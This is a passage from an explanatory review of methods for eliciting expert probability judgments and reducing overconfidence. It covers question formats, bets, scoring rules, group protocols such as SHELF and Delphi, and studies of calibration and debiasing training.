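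Part of this difference may come from how often people changed their answers. Someone who gives the same date twice gains nothing from averaging, and people may repeat themselves more often when nobody tells them to reconsider. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data using measures of accuracy that were unrelated to the share of repeated answers, and the advantage of considering the opposite disappeared. They suggest that people may know when they can't improve on their first answer. In a reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) maintain that their instructions improved accuracy more than simply asking again.

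Even on the favourable reading, a 4% improvement is small. Averaging two estimates from the same person mainly reduces noise, not bias. The average is also a single best guess, so it does not show how wide the person's range should be.

### Question formats for ranges

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend asking experts for the lowest and highest values before their best guess, so that they don't anchor on that guess when giving a range. Asking for the two ends separately may also help, because experts have to search their knowledge twice, but in one experiment this reduced overconfidence only slightly.

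Analysts can also use the fixed-value method, which reverses the usual request for fractiles. The analyst names a value, such as sales of 10,000 copies, and the expert gives the probability that the true figure is lower. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite two studies, from 1978 and 2008, in which this method produced less overconfidence than asking for fractiles. The analyst can name values well outside the range the expert would have considered.

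**Assigning a probability to every interval.** *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) extends the fixed-value idea. The analyst divides all possible values into intervals, and the expert gives each interval a probability so that they add up to 100%. The analyst then works out the expert's range from these probabilities. Suppose someone predicting a percentage gives 8% to the interval 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. Removing 5% of the probability from each end leaves a 90% range of about 47 to 78.

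In three experiments, ranges calculated this way showed significantly less overprecision than ranges that people stated directly. The advantage did not depend on how finely the researchers divided the scale. People who had used the method also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% ranges, according to Haran and colleagues.

In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) object that people may give some probability to an interval just because it is on the screen, even if they think it is impossible. This would widen their ranges without making them less confident. To test this, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In one study, 511 people predicted the winners of four American football games. Some then assigned probabilities to eight possible margins of victory, while others gave a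 90% range. Finally, everyone said how likely their predicted team was to win.

Hu and Simmons expected the method to reduce confidence. In ten studies, it sometimes had no effect but usually increased confidence, apparently because spreading probabilities around a prediction reinforced people's belief in it. They also failed to reproduce the carryover to later ranges.

The wider ranges can still be useful to a decision maker who needs a range that contains the truth, even if it doesn't reflect what the expert believes. But if Hu and Simmons are right, the method leaves the expert's external bias in place and adds a reporting error in the opposite direction. An expert who was already well calibrated would then give ranges that are too wide.

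**The four-step question.** *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compares two ways of asking experts for a range. In the three-point version, the expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and the analyst sets how likely the range should be to contain the truth. In the four-step version, the expert gives the same three estimates and then says how likely the range is to contain the truth. If the expert says 60% and the decision maker needs an 80% range, the analyst widens the range by about half, assuming a bell curve.

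This seems a sensible response to Alpert and Raiffa's finding that students gave similar ranges no matter how certain they were told to be. If people can't match a range to a given probability, they may do better at judging the probability of a range they have already chosen.

The evidence comes from working experts, which is rare in this field. In three studies, 79 specialists in public health and ecology predicted rates of infectious disease or the sizes of marine animal populations. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues report that the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so overconfidence averaged 11.9 points. Most earlier research found much more overconfidence, but it used different questions. Only 58 experts took part in the direct comparison between the two formats. It favoured the four-step question by 0.61 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 (almost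 no benefit) to 1.18 (a very large one).

**Choosing instead of estimating.** In More-or-Less Elicitation, people make repeated choices instead of direct estimates, and a computer keeps track of the range of values those choices have not ruled out. The paper *More-Or-Less Elicitation* compares this method with eight that require direct estimates. Across four experiments covering perception, general knowledge and forecasting, the method greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses.

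### Bets, counterarguments and stretching

Practising analysts often challenge a range after the expert has given it. In *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) tried two common challenges on 110 students in Turin. The students estimated quantities such as the area of Italy. They first gave a lowest and a highest value, and were supposed to be absolutely sure that the truth lay within that range. Half then gave values for stated probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed values inside their own range.

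Some students then had to say whether they could think of any explanation for a true value below their lowest value or above their highest. If they could, they had to widen the range. Others considered two hypothetical bets. In the first, they would lose €100 if the true value was below their lowest value and win €1 if it was not. The second was a similar bet on their highest value. Anyone who refused a bet had to move that end of the range.

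The bet is attractive only to someone who puts the chance of losing below 1 in 101. A student who is absolutely sure of the lowest value should therefore accept it, and refusing shows that the range conflicts with the student's other beliefs. A student who is sincerely overconfident will accept the bet and keep the narrow range. The bet can detect an internal bias or a reporting error, but it can miss an external bias completely.

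Students widened their ranges in only 262 of 824 cases. Counterarguments led to significantly more changes than bets did, but neither improved accuracy much. The truth fell outside 50% of the 90% ranges, when it should have fallen outside 10%. The fixed-value method did slightly better than asking for fractiles, although the difference could have been due to chance.

The real error rate was probably even higher. Ferretti and colleagues excluded 107 answers in which the whole range was above three times the true value or below a third of it. None of these ranges contained the true value, so counting them would raise the rate to about 56%. However, some of these students may have confused their units.

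Every student had started with the extremes, so doing that is not enough to prevent overprecision. The experiment can't show whether it helped, because nobody started with a best guess. Ferretti and colleagues think the fixed-value method did worse than in earlier studies because the values came from the students' own ranges. If a range is too narrow, questions about points inside it won't reveal the problem. The researchers suggest that the analyst supply the limits instead.

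*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2023) reports two follow-up experiments that compared bets, counterarguments and automatic stretching, again using general knowledge questions and both ways of asking. In automatic stretching, the analyst multiplies the width of the expert's first range and then asks all the questions again for the new range. Suppose an expert says that a cost will be between £100 million and £200 million. The analyst might double the width, giving £50 million to £250 million, and ask how likely the cost is to be below £100 million and how likely it is to be above £200 million. An expert who now says 10% for each has cut the probability of the original range to 80%.

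Bets and counterarguments were again not very effective. Stretching gave better results, and it worked best with the fixed-value method. This makes sense if most of the error is in the expert's beliefs. With bets and counterarguments, the expert has to notice that the range is too narrow, while stretching is based on the assumption that it is and makes the expert consider values outside it.

A fixed multiplier is still imprecise because it widens every range by the same factor. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's warning that telling people to spread out their ranges isn't enough, because the error varies so much between questions and between people. Asking again gives the expert a chance to reject the extra width where it isn't needed. But Hu and Simmons's objection applies here too, since experts may give some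 probability to the new values only because the analyst has presented them.

### Rewards for honest answers

An expert who knows the right number may still have a reason to state another. To discourage this, the analyst can pay the expert according to a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Suppose an expert believes that an event has probability p but states r. The expert's expected penalty is:

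p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on the belief, so the expert can't change it. The other term, (r − p)², is zero if the expert states the belief exactly and positive otherwise, so the expert minimizes the expected penalty by being honest.

The same formula shows why the reward can't correct a sincere mistake. Suppose an expert believes 0.9 about events that happen 70% of the time. The average penalty for saying 0.9 is 0.25, and saying 0.7 would reduce it to 0.21. But the expert uses 0.9 as p in the formula, and so expects the lowest penalty from saying 0.9. The expert may study the question more carefully because of the reward, and may learn from a long series of bad scores, but neither lets the expert discover during the interview that the belief is wrong.

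A small lie also costs the expert little. If the analyst pays £100 minus £100 times the Brier score, an expert who believes 0.7 but says 0.6 expects to earn only £1 less than by telling the truth. That loss would hardly deter a sales manager whose bonus depends on beating a low forecast.

Caution about money can also distort the answer. Under the same scheme, an honest answer of 0.7 pays £91 if the event happens and £51 if it doesn't, or £79 on average. Saying 0.5 pays £75 for certain, which a cautious person may prefer. Some schemes avoid this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. However, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson) found that explaining the incentives can itself distort people's answers. It may be better to tell experts that honesty is in their interest and give the formula only to those who ask.

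*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) discusses evidence that people prefer betting on their own ability to betting on an equally likely random event. This can affect the wheel-of-fortune method when the question is about the expert's own performance. Someone who believes they have a 70% chance of passing a test might still prefer betting on themselves to betting on a wheel that is 72% grey. The analyst would then record a probability above 70% and mistakenly attribute it to overconfidence instead of a liking for control.

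The rule for winning a reward also matters. Ferretti and colleagues explained a proper scoring rule to their students in Turin but gave the €100 prize only to the student with the best score. With 110 people competing, a good score was unlikely to win, so giving very narrow ranges and hoping to be lucky could improve a student's chances. The prize may therefore have added to the overprecision it was meant to discourage.

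### How hard the hard biases are

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt are right that overconfidence is hard to correct when people estimate ranges. It seems easier to correct on quiz questions, where writing a full list of reasons removed about two-thirds of it and took about ten extra minutes for every few questions. The term "overconfidence" seems to cover errors that respond quite differently to the same kind of remedy.

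Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that most experts, when asked, prefer to bet on one side of their own median and are then easily persuaded to move it. The students in Turin also preferred one side in 395 of 824 cases. Their medians then moved towards the truth 201 times and away from it 153 times, but among students who had used the fixed-value method, 95 medians moved towards the truth and 96 moved away.

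The bet made the students' answers more consistent but hardly more accurate. How hard a bias is to correct may therefore depend largely on whether the expert already has the information needed. An expert can fix a conflict between two of their own answers once the analyst points it out, but pointing out conflicts helps with a mistake about the world only if the expert also knows something that contradicts it.

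The equal split doesn't fit this pattern well. It is an internal bias, but people may not recognise it, because each answer seems reasonable until they see the same question with different categories. Motivational biases are also hard to correct, because the expert may not want to correct them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several experts with different interests and asking for hypothetical bets against the outcome the expert wants. But they say the evidence for one of these biases, shading judgments to favour a preferred option, is only anecdotal, so it is difficult to know how well any remedy works.

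### Full protocols

A protocol combines such methods into a fixed procedure for the whole elicitation. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) notes that reducing cognitive biases has been the main principle in designing them. Three of the best known are for groups:

- In Delphi, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.
- In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first make private judgments. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which they agree on one set of probabilities that an impartial observer of the discussion might reasonably hold.
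- In IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts answer the four-step question privately, discuss the results, and answer privately again. The analyst then combines the final answers, usually by averaging.

Private first answers should stop experts from anchoring on whoever speaks first, and anonymity should make it harder to defer to a senior colleague. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also cite research showing that groups generate more and better ideas when members work alone before they talk, which matters when experts have to list everything that could go wrong.

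Most of the evidence is about parts of these protocols. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the question that IDEA uses, but not the discussion that follows it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that overconfidence tends to be higher in free discussion than in more structured formats. This is the most relevant finding for Delphi, but it is about structured groups in general.

*Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances* (Alhussain and Oakley, 2017) shows how elicitation with the SHELF software can work. The expert gives plausible limits for the quantity, then a 0.05 and a 0.95 fractile for its average. The software fits a bell curve to these and displays it, and the expert adjusts the numbers until the curve looks right. For example, fractiles of 10 and 30 minutes imply a median of 20, so an expert who thinks 15 is more likely can see at once that the curve doesn't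 match their judgement.

This feedback can catch reporting errors and badly fitting curves, but an overconfident expert will be satisfied with a curve that is too narrow. Alhussain and Oakley asked for extreme fractiles because, in their experience, experts find moderate ones harder to judge, although they knew that calibration tends to get worse as fractiles become more extreme. Their worked example, about how long it takes to translate pages of text, shows that an expert can complete the procedure, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

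A protocol can fail even if each of its parts works alone, because one part can undo the effect of another. Listing reasons for doubt might lower an expert's confidence, for example, and assigning probabilities to every interval might then raise it again, as it often did for Hu and Simmons's participants. To test a whole protocol, researchers would have to give the same questions to similar panels, some using the protocol and some not, and compare each panel's answers with the outcomes.

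Protocols also differ on whether experts should agree. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe one developed for a study of nuclear power plant risks. The experts met to exchange views, studied the problem separately, and met again to discuss their methods but not their probabilities. Each then gave probabilities in a private interview. The group discussed any disagreements, experts could revise their answers, and the analysts averaged the results without asking for consensus. Averaging keeps the full spread of opinion, which helps offset each expert's narrow ranges, but the averaged probabilities may differ from those of every expert on the panel.

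## Training people to judge better

Training is meant to help people judge better on their own long after it ends, whereas better questions and protocols help only while an analyst is there to use them.

*Debiasing* (Fischhoff, 1982) sorts the ways of reducing bias by whether the fault lies in the task, the judge, or a mismatch between the two. A task may be at fault because its instructions are unclear or people have no reason to try, in which case the researcher should repair it. If the judge is at fault, the remedy is training or, if training fails, correcting the answers afterwards, as recalibration does. A mismatch occurs when a capable person gets a fair question in a form that doesn't suit how people think. The researcher can then rearrange the question, for example by splitting it into parts or asking for reasons against the favoured answer.

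*A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) presents debiasing as a choice between changing the person and changing the person's surroundings. A single bias can have several causes. For example, the ranges people give are too narrow partly because of how analysts ask for them and partly because people are too sure of what they know, so training will probably remove only some of the error.

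### Warnings and feedback

Fischhoff listed four kinds of training, each more demanding than the one before: warning people about a bias, describing which way it pushes their answers, giving them feedback on their own answers, and coaching them at length. He mostly reviewed studies of overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that one would have predicted it. Warning people did little to reduce either bias.

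One likely reason is that a warning doesn't tell people how much to adjust their probabilities. Someone who hears that most people are overconfident still doesn't know whether their own 0.9 should be 0.85 or 0.7. They may also assume the warning is about other people.

Feedback can show people how well calibrated their probabilities are. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports two experiments that tested this kind of training. In the first, people attended 11 sessions, and in each they gave 200 probabilities and then received detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment had only three training sessions and showed the same pattern.

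The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. People may have learned a simple adjustment, such as saying 0.8 whenever they would have said 0.9. That would explain both the improvement and its limited transfer, because someone can learn such a rule in one session, but it helps only on tasks where their original error was about the same size.

The kind of feedback matters too. Outcome feedback gives people the right answers, while performance feedback shows them, for example, how often they were right when they said 0.8. Benson and Önkal compared several kinds of feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Calibration feedback improved their calibration.

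Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, review later research and find that performance feedback often helps. The results for outcome feedback are more mixed. It improved calibration in some studies, but in others it turned overconfidence into underconfidence or encouraged hindsight bias.

### An hour of training before a tournament

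The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, tested whether training improves forecasts of real events. For four years, its volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and international conflicts, in the same forecasting tournaments that produced the superforecasters. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course that took less than an hour. According to a calibration guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, the course taught four habits: starting from the record of similar cases, averaging several judgments, using simple models where possible, and watching for biases.

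Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than untrained ones over the four years. If an untrained forecaster scored 0.20, a trained one would score about 0.18 or 0.19. The Behavioural Insights Team also cites an analysis of the tournament that found the training halved overconfidence and the effect lasted into the following year.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that training can improve forecasts, because the researchers assigned people at random and scored their forecasts against what happened. The gain was modest, but the course required few resources. It combined several lessons, so the results don't show which ones helped. The volunteers had also chosen to spend their spare time forecasting, so they may have been more willing to apply the lessons than staff whose employer sends them on a course.

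Ville Satopää and colleagues later investigated where the project's gains came from. Their model separates the effects of bias, information and noise on accuracy. Bias makes forecasts too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the part unrelated to them.

Suppose half of a set of events each have a 0.9 chance of happening and the other half have a 0.5 chance, so that 70% of them happen overall. The table shows how four forecasters would score:

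| What the forecaster says | What is wrong | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the likelier events, 0.5 for the others | Nothing | 0.17 |
| 0.7 every time | Lack of information | 0.21 |
| 0.9 every time | Lack of information, plus bias | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.5 at random | Lack of information, plus noise | 0.25 |

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to three ways of improving forecasts: training people, putting them in teams, and selecting the best forecasters. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, about a quarter from less bias, and about a quarter from more information. The training was designed to combat biases, but it seems to have worked largely by reducing noise.

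This is consistent with the finding that training halved overconfidence, because "bias" has a narrow meaning in the model. When the forecaster who answers at random says 0.9, the event happens only 70% of the time. A calibration curve would show this as overconfidence, but in the model it counts as noise rather than bias.

Averaging several people's forecasts removes much of the noise, so an organisation that already does this would probably gain less from the course than one that relies on a single expert.

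### Games, videos and classes

Most other research on training measures whether people break fewer rules of good reasoning. The best-known example, *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), reports two experiments run in Pittsburgh and funded by the intelligence agency behind the tournaments. Participants either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or spent about an hour playing a detective game. In one game, players searched for a missing neighbour. At the end of each level, players learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on further questions.

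Participants took one test before the training, another right after it, and a third two or three months later. Scores ranged from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (all answers biased).

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biases | Seeking evidence for what one already thinks; explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances; thinking oneself less biased than others | Anchoring; judging probability by resemblance; assuming that others think as one does |
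| People who completed the session | 243 | 238 |
| People who took the last test | 196, after 8 weeks | 192, after 12 weeks |
| Fall in bias score after the game | 46% at once, 35% later | 32% at once, 24% later |
| Fall in bias score after the video | 19% at once, 20% later | 26% at once, 19% later |

The video taught people to recognise biases better than the game did. Straight after the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising and distinguishing the three biases, while players scored 59. But the players' own answers were less biased, so being able to name a bias evidently does not ensure that people avoid it. This fits the early finding about warnings. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the game reduced bias more because it gave people personal feedback and practice, although it also took twice as long.

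Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again. The tests also didn't measure whether anyone's probabilities were accurate. For example, a player who learns from the game to avoid conjunction errors may be just as wrong as before about how probable each event is.

A much longer course had larger effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 American students who took a semester of critical thinking with 284 who took other philosophy courses. The critical thinking students learned five rules, including to account for regression to the mean and to disregard money already lost when deciding whether to continue. They began with easy cases, in which almost everyone accepts the rule, and spent the rest of the semester learning to recognise harder ones.

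Each test question gave some facts and a conclusion that broke one of the rules. Students rated how strongly the facts supported the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason), so lower ratings were better. On regression to the mean, the trained students' average fell from 4.5 to 2.0 over the semester, while the other students' average rose slightly, from 4.7 to 5.0. Training helped on four of the rules, with effects of 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations. An effect of 1 would put the average trained student ahead of about 84% of untrained ones. Training had no clear effect on the gambler's fallacy, probably because both groups already did well on that question.

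Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions about the same rules. Bishop and colleagues report effects of 0.83 to 1.06 for the four rules, but these figures summarise the pattern across all three tests. On the last test alone, the trained students were ahead by about 0.6 standard deviations on regression to the mean and 1.5 on considering the alternatives to a choice. These are large effects for a course that had ended more than a year earlier.

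The evidence is weaker than the size of the effects suggests. Only 28 of the 94 students had taken the critical thinking course. Students chose their own courses, each test had one question per rule, and one of the researchers taught the classes. Someone who remembers to allow for regression to the mean should make better forecasts, but Bishop and colleagues didn't ask the students to make any.

Professional risk analysts have also received debiasing training. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested 118 master's students and 71 of the experts who prepare one European country's national risk assessment. The 71 were more than half of all such analysts in that country, but 15 of them didn't give valid responses. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a talk on biases and a group exercise adapted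 from the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Analysts were less prone than students to look only for evidence that would confirm an idea, even on questions unrelated to national risk. Both groups improved after the training, but the analysts still gave the biased answer to at least 35% of the questions, and the students to at least 45%. People who became more willing to admit their bias were no more likely than others to become less biased.

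Heerma van Voss and colleagues also had no untrained group, and they did not test whether the improvement lasted. They suggest that such training can improve national risk forecasts, but they measured how people test ideas and did not score any forecasts. Scoring them would be difficult, because a flood with a 1% annual chance may not happen for decades.

### What the reviews add up to

Single studies can overstate the effect of training, so reviews of many studies are a better guide. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of training in education, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 trials whose results could be combined, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.39. The average trained student therefore did better than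 about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

Swaryandini and colleagues single out judging by resemblance as a bias that is difficult to overcome, yet scores for it improved more than any others in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment. That experiment had no untrained group for comparison, which may explain part of the difference.

Even 0.26 may be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every study either had a high risk of bias in its methods or gave too little detail to assess that risk. They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to publish successful trials.

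In an extreme case, publication bias could make a course look about five times as effective as it is. Suppose a course improves scores by 0.1 standard deviations, and many researchers test it with 50 people in each group. Their results will typically differ from the truth by about 0.2, so a trial will show a statistically significant benefit only if it measures an effect of about 0.4 or more. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be nearly 0.5. Real journals are less selective, but the error is in the same direction.

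There is even less evidence that the effects of training last and carry over to real decisions. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) screened 52 articles for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training or observed their behaviour in a realistic new setting, and only 12 qualified. Eleven of these were about games or videos, and they covered many of the same biases. Only one of the 12 tested behaviour in a new setting, and it found some signs of transfer. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that training substantially improves real decisions.

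*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed a broader set of experiments, 32 of which tested training, warnings or feedback. Of these, 23 were in laboratories and only five were in the field. Another 62 experiments tested changes to how people receive information or options. Fasolo and colleagues found none that directly compared the two approaches, so an organisation can't tell from this research whether to train its staff or change how it presents information and options to them.

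The larger gap is that, of the training experiments described here, only those of the Good Judgment Project and Benson and Önkal scored people's forecasts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also compared people's probabilities with the facts, but they used general knowledge questions whose answers the researchers already had. The meta-analysis combined training's effects on how often people commit biases, and most of the studies of games and videos used similar tests. Researchers favor such tests partly because they give results the same day, while scoring forecasts requires a long wait for the outcomes of many events.

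The Behavioural Insights Team wants calibration to become the standard measure of whether training works. It cites a review of 56 studies in which teaching people how to learn improved their calibration by about 0.57 standard deviations. The most effective methods helped learners reflect on what they knew. Measuring this kind of calibration comes closer to measuring external bias than testing people on rules does, but a student who can judge how well they know a subject may still be badly calibrated about next year's inflation.

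Calibration alone would be an incomplete measure as well, because it ignores resolution, which Brier scores reward.

### When training goes too far

Training that lowers everyone's confidence will look successful if researchers test it only where people are overconfident. Kelly and Mandel avoided this problem, partly by luck, when they tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course gave repeated feedback and taught people to start with very wide ranges, compare their answers with bets, and assume they were wrong and explain why.

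Each test had 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities had more people, and 20 questions asking for a 90% range for a city's population. The analysts began overconfident on the ranges and improved a great deal. They began underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more underconfident.

After the course, the analysts' confidence in their true-or-false answers was more than 10 percentage points too low, while their 90% ranges still contained the truth less than 80% of the time. Because these errors run in opposite directions, they nearly cancel when averaged over both kinds of question. Average overconfidence therefore fell from 21 percentage points to 1, even though the analysts were not well calibrated on either kind.

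Analysts who improved more on one kind of question did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general without making them better at judging how much they knew. Their study had no untrained comparison group, but simply taking the test twice is unlikely to explain such a large improvement in the ranges.

Lowering people's confidence can make their forecasts worse. If an analyst assigns a probability of 0.8 to events that happen 90% of the time, the calibration penalty is 0.01. If a course persuades the analyst to say 0.7 instead, the penalty rises to 0.04. The forecasts also become less useful to a decision maker, who may put off a necessary decision because the analyst sounds unsure.

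Bishop and colleagues checked for a similar problem by including two arguments that broke none of the rules. Sixteen months after the course, trained students rated the support for one of these at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for the other students. This may be a sign of too much scepticism, but it could also reflect sensible caution, and the difference is small compared with the trained students' improvement on the faulty arguments.

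Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that were underconfident overall, perhaps because analysts expect more blame for a confident mistake than for a vague answer. A course that teaches underconfident analysts to doubt themselves could make their forecasts worse. An employer should therefore score a sample of its experts' real forecasts before deciding what to teach them.
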